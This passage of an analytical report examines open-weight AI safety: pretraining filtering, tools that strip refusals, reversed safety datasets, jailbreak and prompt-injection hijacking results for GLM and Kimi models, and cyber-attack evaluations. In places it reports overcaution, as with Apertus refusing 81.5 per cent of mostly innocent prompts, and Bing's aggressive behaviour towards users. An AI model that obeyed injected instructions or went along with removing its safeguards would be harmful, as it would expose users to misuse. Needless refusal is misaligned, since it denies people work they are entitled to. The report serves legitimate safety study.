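Filtering is cheap for a developer that is already paying for pretraining. Take a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text. By the same rule as before, pretraining needs

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²³ operations

A filter that uses 1 per cent of the pretraining compute needs about 7 × 10²¹ operations, some 50,000 times as many as the small fine-tuning run that cost 30 cents. At the same GPU speed and price, the filter would cost about $15,000 and pretraining about $1.5 million.

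The actual cost could be much higher. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering run used 80 GPUs for about a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU-hours, to process roughly 550 billion tokens. At that rate, filtering 15 trillion tokens would cost nearly $240,000. Much of the extra cost is probably waste, since the GPUs sit idle while the keyword search runs on ordinary processors, and a better-organised run should cost less. Mistakes are also expensive, because a developer may discover that its filter missed something only after training has finished, and then has to either release the model anyway or pay for pretraining again.

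The cost of filtering depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model, so its share of the budget shrinks as models grow. The computing cost is therefore a poor reason for a company like Moonshot AI not to filter, and losing useful abilities is a better reason.

| Defence | Who can apply it | What a downstream developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data filtering | Developers that pretrain their own models | Start from a filtered model |
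| Modular training | Developers that pretrain their own models | Start from a version without the sensitive modules |
| Unlearning and tamper-resistant training | Anyone with the weights and enough GPUs | Apply it to a copy, and test again after any further training |
| Tampering evaluation | Anyone with the weights and enough GPUs | Run a standard set of tests before publishing a modified model |

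A small team can afford a basic tampering evaluation. Hossain and colleagues published their tests as a free toolkit. They used nine kinds of tampering with 40 settings each, for a total of 360 training runs or similar trials per model. If each took one GPU-hour, they would cost about $1,080, and a team could reduce that by trying fewer settings. An evaluation like OpenAI's is out of reach because it needs specialist biology data and people who can interpret the results. The team also needs to be willing to keep the weights private if the results are bad.

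Safeguards researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) rated training data curation and audits with full access to the model as two of the most important measures for open-weight models. They call the ratings best guesses, and several AISI staff had worked on the filtering study, but the evidence on added defences supports the ratings. AISI also lists releasing a model in stages, so the developer has time to notice problems while it can still withdraw access.

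A team that cannot pretrain a model can benefit from filtering pretraining data only if someone else publishes a good filtered model. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code, but the models are meant for research and are much weaker than popular ones of the same size. AISI says that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have all reported some work on filtering, but that few details of their methods or results are public. A start-up choosing between two strong open-weight models may therefore have to test both to find out which contains less information about dangerous biology.

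## Can published safety research make models less safe?

People who want to weaken a model's safeguards can read published safety research too. It can show them how to remove safeguards, give them data for training a harmful model, or make models in general more capable. The evidence is clearest for the removal of safeguards.

### Software that removes refusals

Researchers study what happens inside a model when it refuses a request, partly to make refusals harder to break. The same knowledge also helps people who want to remove refusals. In late 2025 a programmer released free software, based on such research, that automatically removes a model's refusals.

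Journalists at the Financial Times used the software on Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. According to their May 2026 report, reprinted by the Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, the programmer said that people had made more than 3,500 altered models with his software and that these had been downloaded 13 million times.

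*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), an independent count by the security firm 10a Labs, covers models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026 whose makers had deliberately removed the refusals. It lists 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 compressed copies, which are easier to run on a home computer. Altered models are hard to suppress because deleting an original leaves its copies in place.

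The two figures of about 3,500 match only by coincidence. 10a Labs counted models altered by any method, and its monthly figures imply that roughly 800 of the originals came from this software. The programmer's total may be higher because it runs to May, includes copies, or covers models that the firm's search missed. 10a Labs did not count downloads, so the figure of 13 million downloads is the programmer's own claim.

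10a Labs' count is also rough, because the firm had GPT-5 sort 17,727 search results and no person checked the labels. Other researchers got different totals. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) drew on 8,608 repositories, and *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) counted 11,598 models, apparently including some that never had refusal training. There are clearly thousands of altered models, but nobody has a precise number.

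It is harder to tell how much harm these models do. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended them, and classified a quarter as explicitly malicious. New applications started to multiply in mid-2025, months before the removal software came out, and 10a Labs links the rise to a service that made altered models easy to install. The software therefore seems to have increased the supply of altered models more than their use. Private use leaves few traces because the models run on people's own computers. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* contains mostly anecdotal evidence, such as a claim in a pro-ISIS chat room that somebody had used an "uncensored" model to research explosives for an attack.

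### Was removal already cheap?

People who favour publication can reply that removing refusals took little computing even before this research appeared, and they are partly right. The usual method was fine-tuning. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* counted new models without refusals and found that their number was already growing in April 2023, more than a year before the research behind the software. *Malla* (2024), a study of AI services for criminals, found that at least three of the services ran on open models without refusals.

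But skill was a bigger obstacle than money. According to 10a Labs, removing refusals required a working knowledge of a model's internals before November 2025, and only a single command afterwards. The number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338. The number of people or groups publishing them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055, with about 92 new publishers a month, up from 29.

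Some of that growth would have happened anyway as better open-weight models came out, but the software accounted for more than half of the new originals in its first month, so it almost certainly caused much of the increase. The research is less responsible than the software, which came out more than a year later, and somebody might have automated fine-tuning instead. The reply therefore holds for skilled attackers, who lost little by waiting for the research, but not for the much larger number of people who could not have altered a model on their own.

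### Datasets and benchmarks in the wrong hands

Safety datasets can be used to make models less safe. *Safer-Instruct* (2023), which introduced a way to produce preference data automatically, warns that someone could train a harmful model by swapping the preferred and rejected answers. The researchers did not consider the risk particularly new, but they required users of their dataset to sign an agreement to use it ethically.

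Someone has probably already reversed another safety dataset. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) trained models on a dataset called Harmful SafeRLHF, whose name suggests that it came from the safety dataset SafeRLHF. The researchers kept their models private, but the dataset was already public. 10a Labs found 178 malicious datasets on Hugging Face but does not report how many came from safety research. Anyone with an altered model can have it write harmful examples, so a reversed dataset probably saves an attacker some time but doesn't let them do much that they couldn't do already.

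Benchmarks can also expose harmful text directly. When Chu and colleagues tested benchmark code, they also looked for ethical guidance and found it in only 6 per cent of cases. The stored results of JailbreakBench included 940 successful jailbreaks, with complete phishing instructions and defamatory articles. Anybody could read them in plain text, and the licence permits almost any use.

The damage from those 940 answers is probably small, since fairly old models wrote them and any altered model could write more. Chu and colleagues recommend prominent warnings, which would do little to stop someone looking for phishing instructions. Leaving out the models' answers would be more effective. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) published its prompts, grading rules and code without them. A small developer loses little, because it wants to test its own model's answers, though it can't check how the benchmark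 graded other models.

### When safety methods make models more capable

Safety research can also speed up AI development in general. The best-known dispute is about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which some researchers worked on for safety reasons and OpenAI used to train ChatGPT.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. He argued that researchers need to put basic solutions into practice before they can make progress on harder safety problems. He also thought the side effects were small, because the few people who work on safety are not trying to make models more capable and contribute only a small part of total progress. In his view, companies would have adopted human feedback eventually. He argued that if safety researchers had avoided it, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress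 would have been more abrupt once they recognized their mistake.

In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and attributed most of that effect to human feedback. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was an easy-to-use assistant, released when few people knew how good language models had become. He thought OpenAI could have achieved much the same result by training the model on examples of good conversations.

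Christiano and the critic disagreed less about the numbers than it first appeared. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at between $200 billion and $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would be an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano guessed that this might bring forward artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can, by a week or two. The critic thought the extra money would have three to five times the effect of average AI investment, bringing it forward by three to ten weeks. These figures are guesses, and people who agreed on them could still disagree about whether a few weeks matter.

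The critic's best evidence was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved aggressively towards users in early 2023 and which the critic considered commercially unusable. This evidence is inconclusive because the claim that Microsoft trained the chatbot without human feedback was another commenter's guess. Comparisons between OpenAI's earlier models are also inconclusive, because the company may have changed their training data along with the method.

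Christiano's critics also argue that his work on human feedback either made no difference, because companies would have adopted the method anyway, or did harm, because they would not have. He answered that it matters when a method arrives, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. That is a fair answer, but if earlier safety progress counts in his favour, earlier capability gains must count against him. Small developers, at least, benefited from this research, which led to DPO.

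### Does a publication help attackers or defenders more?

The dispute over human feedback is about the speed of AI progress. For deliberate misuse, *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a more precise way to judge a publication. The criteria are whether attackers would have found the knowledge anyway, whether they can use it, whether defenders can turn it into an effective protection, and how quickly that protection can spread. The framework leaves out the other benefits of open science, so it is not enough on its own to decide whether to publish.

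Publishing a software flaw usually helps defenders. Programmers can often write a complete fix within weeks, and automatic updates deliver it. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 paper showing that anyone with one ordinary key to a building could work out its master key. The only complete fix was to replace the locks in each building.

A publication helps attackers most when they are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls into that zone depends on the form of the publication, because people need much less skill to use working code than to use an idea, which mainly helps experts. The removal software reached many people who could not have used a paper.

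The table shows how these questions apply to research on how models refuse requests and to O'Brien and colleagues' finding that filtering pretraining data can keep hazardous knowledge out of a model.

| Question | How models refuse | Filtering pretraining data |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have found it anyway? | Skilled attackers could already remove refusals by fine-tuning | Perhaps, but it is of little use to them |
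| Can attackers use it? | Yes, on any suitable model they can download | Barely, because filtering happens before the model exists |
| Can defenders act on it? | Partly, but they have no lasting fix for open weights | Yes, if they pretrain their own models |
| How does the protection spread? | It cannot reach copies that people already have | New filtered models pass it on to everything built from them |

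Attackers can use the refusal research immediately, while defenders gain less from it. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) introduced a free scanner that looks for signs of altered safety training. A start-up could use it to check a model downloaded from a stranger, but someone who wants an altered model has no reason to run it. The refusal research also gave developers evidence that refusals are fragile, though earlier fine-tuning experiments had already shown this.

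Publishing the filtering result is much easier to justify, because nobody can use filtering to make a finished model more dangerous. Releasing the tools needs more care, since a filter that recognises hazardous documents could also help someone collect them. O'Brien and colleagues reduced this risk by targeting knowledge that is fairly harmless in itself. By filtering their data, a few companies that pretrain models could protect a very large number of downstream developers. The protection would spread slowly, because it only comes with new models, but attackers would gain almost nothing in the meantime.

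Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that filtering could leave models "naive" and unable to recognise malicious use, although Rathi and Radford's results are some evidence against this. Even if he is right, the mistake would be relying too much on filtering, and the published research would still have given attackers very little.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication harms security more than it helps for a significant fraction of AI research, and that this happens more often than in computer security. They wrote this before ChatGPT and were thinking mainly of fake text and cloned voices. The refusal research fits their conclusion fairly well, especially after someone turned it into software, but the filtering research does not.

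### What researchers publish, and what it costs small developers

Full openness is easiest for a small developer, who gets papers, code and data without having to ask. Its supporters often borrow their case from computer security. When OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake text, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that the delay was futile. GitHub similarly argues that code which could help build malware or exploits "provides a net benefit to the security community". That is often true for software flaws, because programmers can fix them, but the argument is weak for refusal-removal software, because open-weight developers have no fix for it.

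Openness hurts small developers when they publish their own models. The programmer who wrote the removal software says he stripped the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. A three-person group can hardly expect its model's refusals to last longer, and the altered copies may still carry the group's name.

Other researchers publish only part of their work or delay publication. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024) describes a method for finding harmless-looking training data that damages a model's safety. The researchers released part of the harmful dataset they used and offered the rest on request. They also argued that their work added no risk, because the models they tested were available in versions without safety training. Shevlane and Dafoe distrust this kind of argument. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make,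 since many small contributions can add up.

Partial release slows small developers down and sometimes keeps them from getting the withheld material at all. A volunteer without a university address may get no reply to a request for data, and a start-up may not know whether an agreement allows commercial use. Delaying release can be worse, because open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months. If a company held back a safety method for half a year, small developers could already have models that needed it by the time it came out. A delay makes more sense when defenders can use the time to prepare a fix, as software companies do.

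The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studied how to align very advanced AI, adopted the strictest publication policy. *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) announced that MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay internal unless someone decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit.

MIRI worried that a better understanding of alignment might also help people build more capable AI, and that nobody could tell in advance whether it would. Its example of a discovery that would be safe to share was interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors but does not make computers faster. Probability theory looked just as abstract, but it was central to the development of modern machine learning. MIRI also had more ordinary reasons for secrecy. Its researchers found that they thought more freely in private,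 and writing up half-formed ideas for outsiders took time.

MIRI expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks, including more difficulty in hiring and fundraising, less feedback, and fewer useful ideas for researchers elsewhere, but thought it would still speed up its work overall. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said in Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that the experiment would at least generate data about the consequences. The experiment has produced little data that outsiders can use. MIRI later shifted towards policy and outreach, a change readers discussed under *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, but outsiders cannot judge whether secrecy helped without seeing the unpublished results.

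Chatbot start-ups lost little when MIRI stopped publishing, because MIRI's work was too theoretical to use in a product. They would lose much more if researchers working on data filtering or guard classifiers stopped too. The start-ups would have to develop their own safeguards or do without, and they might never learn that someone had already solved their problem.

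## Do the large open-weight developers use it?

The documents and models of the largest open-weight developers, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, suggest that they use some published safety research, mainly to make a model behave well as released. There is much less evidence that they use the research on what happens once other people can change the weights. These companies have the money and staff that start-ups may lack, so their limited use of the research suggests that access to it is not all that matters.

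### What the companies report

Casper and colleagues read the technical reports and model cards of ten popular model families to see which safeguards the developers described. They chose the most downloaded model from each of the ten organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads as of 15 October 2025, counting only organisations that had released a general-purpose model that year. They looked for five kinds of safeguard that matter especially for open weights: safety-related data curation, tamper-resistant training, tampering evaluations, staged deployment and provenance. Staged deployment means letting a limited group use a model before publishing its weights. Provenance methods help people identify a model and trace how others have changed it.

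| Model family | Developer | Safety-related data curation | Tampering evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 | IBM | Dedicated section | No mention |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | Paragraph | Separate paper |
| Nemotron Nano | Nvidia | Paragraph | No mention |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | Paragraph | No mention |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | One to three sentences | No mention |
| Gemma 3 | Google | One to three sentences | No mention |
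| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | No mention | No mention |
| EXAONE Deep | LG | No mention | No mention |
| LLaDA-8B | GSAI-ML, a university group | No mention | No mention |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | No mention | No mention |

Six of the ten developers mentioned data curation, and only OpenAI reported tampering evaluations. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged deployment or provenance. Casper and colleagues also checked six image and video generators that other researchers had linked to deepfakes. Two of their developers mentioned data curation, and none mentioned anything else on the list.

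All five American companies in the table mentioned data curation, but only one of the other five developers, Alibaba, did. With so few developers, the difference may only mean that American companies write longer safety sections. Filtering is also probably less common than the total of six suggests, because some of those developers were describing data for later stages of training, and filtering is most effective at keeping hazardous knowledge out of a model during pretraining.

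The survey counts what developers reported, and Casper and colleagues warn that "no mention" does not mean a developer did nothing. They also did not judge whether the reported safeguards worked. OpenAI, for instance, counts as reporting data curation, although its own comparison with a closed model found no substantial effect from its filter. The survey left out ordinary refusal training and content filters because these are not specific to open weights, so DeepSeek may have done a fair amount of safety work that the survey would not have counted.

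Casper and colleagues offer three explanations for the lack of documentation. Developers may not be using these safeguards, they may be using them without documenting it, or the methods may not yet be good enough to use. The explanation probably differs by safeguard.

Tamper-resistant training is the clearest case of a method that isn't good enough. Outsiders have broken the published defences, often quickly, so a company loses little by leaving them out. Provenance methods have similar problems. A watermark hidden in a model can become undetectable after ordinary fine-tuning or compression, and current methods would need millions of comparisons to work out how all the models on Hugging Face are related.

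Undocumented use is most plausible for data curation. Developers already filter their pretraining text for quality, and Casper and colleagues describe blocking websites full of adult or toxic content as common practice. A company could do this without calling it a safety measure, but it is less likely to have built a filter for hazardous biology without reporting it.

The most likely explanation for the lack of published tampering evaluations is that most developers did not run them. A company can run a basic version with its existing fine-tuning skills, and would have good reason to publish reassuring results. Alarming results would be a reason not to publish, but few companies would go looking for them. However, several of the ten models came out before OpenAI had published a worked example, and there is still no standard procedure.

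### How GLM-5.2 responds to misuse

Outside tests can show how a model behaves even if its developer has documented very little. CAISI downloaded the weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and ran them on its own servers for its July 2026 assessment of the model, which had mixed results.

CAISI wrote 30 requests with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose, such as sabotage or getting past a company's cyber defences. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then added a jailbreak, choosing the most effective of 30 public ones for each model, and GLM-5.2 still refused most of the requests. The jailbreaks often made the answers less useful, as measured by the number of relevant keywords in the answers. Z.ai has evidently trained the model to refuse such requests, and has done so competently.

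By contrast, GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it from ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which models build working attacks on the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. The tasks don't state a malicious purpose, so an attacker could apparently get the same help by leaving out the motive. Refusing would also have had a drawback, as Hugging Face found when closed models blocked its investigation.

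GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct, so the result doesn't show how much GLM-5.2 would help somebody make a weapon.

CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was potentially more robust against jailbreaks than the other Chinese models in its safeguard and security tests, DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, and probably more robust against agent hijacking by prompt injection. The hijacking tests used emails, calendar events and documents, and none of 31 public attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI also used an automated system to develop new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones, though this test covered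 only one malicious task and one way of planting it.

All three Chinese companies could read the same papers on jailbreaks and prompt injection, so access can't explain the differences between them. Z.ai may have put more work into safety training. It may also have been lucky, because a model that follows its user's instructions better might be less likely to follow someone else's.

The comparison with American models is slightly uneven. CAISI tested the American models with their companies' filters on, as ordinary customers use them, and GLM-5.2 with no added filter, as someone who downloads it would use it. This is a sensible way to compare what the public can get, but it means the gap comes partly from filters, which a hosting firm could add to GLM-5.2, and partly from how Z.ai trained the model.

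### Why another test found no refusals

SaferAI's August 2026 result looks much worse for Z.ai, because GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks. According to The Next Web, which took the result from a TechCrunch report, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

On cyber tasks, the two evaluations probably agree. SaferAI used a benchmark of tasks, and CAISI also saw no refusals when it gave GLM-5.2 benchmark tasks instead of openly criminal requests. The biology results are harder to reconcile, because GLM-5.2 refused some of CAISI's sensitive questions. SaferAI's tasks were dual-use, meaning they could serve a harmless purpose, so they may have seemed more innocent. SaferAI's headline result alone would wrongly suggest that Z.ai had done no refusal training.

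Test results also depend on how evaluators reach a model. A company can put filters in front of the model on its own service. If the service refuses a tester's dangerous request, the refusal may come from the model's weights or from a filter, and the filter is not included in the download. If the tester gets a full answer, neither stopped the request. Testing through the company's service can therefore reveal missing safeguards, but a refusal there is only weak evidence that the downloaded copy would also refuse.

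CAISI avoided this problem by running the weights itself, and it cautions that tests through Z.ai's interface could give different results. It used only prompts and left the model's refusals in place, and it calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, so they must have tested the model before its weights were public. They say the hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run.

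Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from trying to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. Moonshot's usual filters failed along with the model's training if they were on during the evaluation. If Moonshot had switched them off for the evaluators, the result reflects only the model, which is what anyone with the weights now has.

Kimi K3's limited ability to carry out cyberattacks offered some protection where its safeguards did not. The most serious outcome in ExploitBench is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 did not achieve this in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models achieved it in 20 on average. In the simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models.

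Still, Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. But the simulated network had no defenders, and the assessment was preliminary. The estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is based only on ExploitBench.

Moonshot still published the weights, under its own licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The company may have judged that a model this far behind the frontier was safe enough to release. That would be defensible, but it depends on the next model also being weak, and Z.ai announced a much stronger one three weeks after the assessment.

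### GLM-5.3's delayed weights

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that selected security partners got access to the model in controlled environments, and that only they could use the most sensitive exploit features. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, an AI governance organisation, told Reuters that he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously cited safety publicly as a reason to delay an open release, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

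This was staged deployment, one of the practices that Casper and colleagues had not found in any of their ten documents a year earlier. Z.ai also tested how dangerous the model was and published the unflattering results. In Z.ai's own ExploitBench tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent, compared with 24.4 for GLM-5.2 and 32.2 for Kimi K3. Z.ai writes in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected".

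Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find software flaws by letting it practise. But according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai had not intended the model to get so much better at turning flaws into attacks.

All of this improvement came from further training on the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights had been public since June. Anyone with similar training tasks and enough computing power might have made GLM-5.2 similarly dangerous. A tampering evaluation that included serious cyber training could have given Z.ai some warning before it released GLM-5.2. The immediate risk was probably small because few outsiders could match Z.ai's training, but the purpose of a worst-case test is to measure how dangerous a model could become with further training.

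Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model's weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August. Under an unusual clause in the licence, a company that sells access to hosted models and has revenue above $10 billion over twelve months, counting its affiliates, must pass a security review by Z.ai before using GLM-5.3 commercially. Z.ai decides what the review covers. The clause could lead the largest cloud companies to add filters, which would protect against misuse by many of their customers. It doesn't cover smaller hosts, and criminals would ignore it. The clause may also have a commercial purpose.

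It is hard to tell what the two weeks of hardening achieved, and Cornelißen thinks outsiders cannot judge. Z.ai's model card gives results for 16 benchmarks, including three on cyber ability, but none on whether the model refuses malicious requests. If Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic are right that the safeguards are weak, the hardening achieved little.

Z.ai's delay was also short, only three days longer than the gap of up to 11 days that Moonshot had planned between launching Kimi K3 and publishing its weights. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register for their strongest cyber models and have set no date for lifting the restriction. Z.ai admitted that it would lose control over how people modify and use GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. Hugging Face has since recorded about 410,000 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions. The smallest of the first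 compressed versions took up 217 gigabytes, which is too large for most home computers, but a well-funded criminal group could still run it.

With this release, Z.ai may have helped defenders more by finding software flaws than through its models' safeguards. It opened a public ledger of flaws that its models had found in open-source projects, by its own count 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, including parts of the Linux operating system. It also offered free scans to maintainers of such projects. Fixing a flaw protects everyone who installs the update, even against attackers who have removed the model's refusals.

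### Guard models and promises

At least four of the ten open-weight developers in the survey publish their own safety tools. Casper and colleagues note that Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have released guard classifiers alongside their models, and OpenAI has released gpt-oss-safeguard. Alibaba built a multilingual guard even though it wrote no more than three sentences about data curation for Qwen3. Customers can use a guard classifier as a product, whereas the benefit of filtering training data is hard for them to see. A separate guard also leaves the main model as capable as before, so it is an easy safeguard for an open-weight company to offer.

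Companies have been slower to put safety commitments in writing. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that by November 2025 at least 12 companies had a frontier safety framework, which is a safety policy like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. That was more than twice as many as at the start of the year. Z.ai published no such framework for GLM-5.2, The Next Web reports, and did not answer TechCrunch's questions.

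Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, had promised to do better when it signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, agreed to publish a framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a separate set of voluntary safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance.

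Such a framework is supposed to govern decisions like the delay of GLM-5.3, but Z.ai seems to have decided case by case. Without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell what result would have made the company wait longer or keep the weights private. Özcan and colleagues describe the same problem across the industry. With no common standard for open release, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

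Having a framework would not show that a developer uses safety research either. Özcan and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot check whether companies follow their frameworks. Z.ai held back its weights for safety reasons without having a framework, while Meta had one and released models without a public assessment against it. Written promises are therefore weak evidence of what Chinese or American companies do.

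### Which knowledge has spread

Bengio and colleagues write that closed companies often adopt techniques and safety practices from work on open-weight models, and that improvements in closed systems often inform open-source research. Informing research is different from a company such as Moonshot putting a closed competitor's safeguards into its own product.

The safety knowledge that has clearly reached at least some large open-weight developers is about how a model behaves in ordinary use. GLM-5.2 refuses openly malicious requests and resists public hijacking attacks, and several companies can build a good guard classifier. Z.ai knows how to measure offensive cyber ability and how to report software flaws. These methods work much the same way on open and closed models, and most of them also make the product better. For example, a business that lets an agent read its email needs the agent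 to ignore instructions from strangers, whether or not the business cares about AI safety.

Even the large open-weight developers use published safety research unevenly. DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 resisted hijacking less well than GLM-5.2. All three Chinese developers also trailed American companies on biology safety, where refusing requests doesn't attract customers.

Knowledge about the worst case, in which a capable person deliberately modifies the weights to make the model more dangerous, has spread least. Apart from OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, Z.ai's precautions with GLM-5.3 came closest to addressing this case, but Z.ai has not reported what happens when someone fine-tunes the model to attack. Filtering hazardous biology from pretraining data has also spread little outside the United States. Among the surveyed language-model developers there, only Alibaba mentioned data curation.

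Neither gap seems to come from ignorance. OpenAI described its worst-case tests in a public paper, and O'Brien and colleagues released their filtering code. Companies that can train models with hundreds of billions of parameters have the expertise to understand both. However, no company has a version of tamper-resistant training that reliably works, so even better-informed developers would have good reason to leave it out.

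## Do small groups and people who modify models use it?

The public laboratory behind Apertus has run a kind of worst-case test that most large open-weight companies have not reported. Some start-ups document almost no safety work, in one case on principle. People who fine-tune models can weaken the models' safeguards without noticing.

### Public laboratories that train their own models

Two Swiss universities, ETH Zürich and EPFL, lead the Apertus project with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) lists a core team of 23 people and about 90 other contributors. The team extended the two existing Apertus models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The main training runs took about 2 million GPU-hours, or $6 million at the $3 an hour assumed earlier. That is far more than a volunteer group could pay, but little compared with what Moonshot AI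 can raise.

Most of the team's safety methods came from published research. They removed toxic text from the pretraining data, included about 16,000 refusal examples among 3.7 million fine-tuning examples, and then trained both models with DPO. In a final stage, they also trained the smaller model to follow a published charter, much as Constitutional AI does. According to *Apertus* (2025), the report on the first version, the team plans to revise the charter with public participation.

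The team also prepared for people changing the weights. Xu and colleagues cite the EleutherAI filtering study to argue that a developer must measure a model's dangerous abilities separately from its refusals. They stripped the refusals from every release candidate, tested by hand whether the models would help with weapons, child sexual abuse, and other harms, and gave the stripped copies to outside evaluators. A single harm that was both likely and severe could have blocked the release. Research on how models refuse led to the refusal-removal software, but here it also helped a developer check for dangerous abilities before release.

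This test was more basic than OpenAI's for gpt-oss. Removing refusals shows what a model can already do, but OpenAI also trained its altered copies to be better at biology and cyberattacks. The Swiss team keeps its detailed criteria private because they could help malicious users. It also offers its review only on request, so most readers have to trust the result.

Xu and colleagues did publish their benchmark results, including some for other developers' models. The table shows results from two of the benchmarks. HarmBench measures how often harmful requests succeed, with and without human-written jailbreaks, and WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects. OLMo 3 comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit that publishes its models' training data and code.

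| Model | Developer | Harmful requests that succeeded | Correct answers on hazardous subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Swiss public laboratories | 26.5% | 53.5% |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | Swiss public laboratories | 29.1% | 56.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | Ai2 | 21.0% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Alibaba | 1.6% | 45.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 39.2% | 57.1% |

Both non-profit developers' models resisted attacks better than Meta's older model but much worse than Alibaba's. The smaller Apertus model complied with only 1.3 per cent of harmful requests when asked directly, but with 31.5 per cent when the tests used jailbreaks. The WMDP scores are harder to interpret, because a model can guess many of the biology answers from their length.

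The safety training also made the Apertus models overcautious. On a set of prompts that sound harmful but are mostly innocent, the smaller model refused 3.6 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and 81.5 per cent after the later alignment stages. Most of the increase came from DPO. Xu and colleagues point out that some of these prompts deserve a refusal, so the trend is more reliable than the final figure. The model may well still refuse an innocent question, although almost a third of jailbreak attempts against it succeed.

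The Apertus team says the main protection against malicious use of its models is their limited capability. This is probably right, but the protection will weaken as the models improve. Filtering hazardous knowledge out of the pretraining data would give longer-lasting protection. The EleutherAI study on filtering came out in the same year as the first Apertus models, probably too late for the team to build on it, and the team trained version 1.5 starting from those models' weights. A laboratory that learns about filtering after pretraining may have to wait until it next trains a model from scratch to use it.

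Published tools also needed adapting. Probes for detecting false statements worked on Meta's Llama 3.1 but at first failed on the smaller Apertus model, because its internal activations grew about a hundredfold towards the deeper layers. After the researchers corrected for this, a probe scored 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A start-up without interpretability researchers might have concluded that the method did not work.

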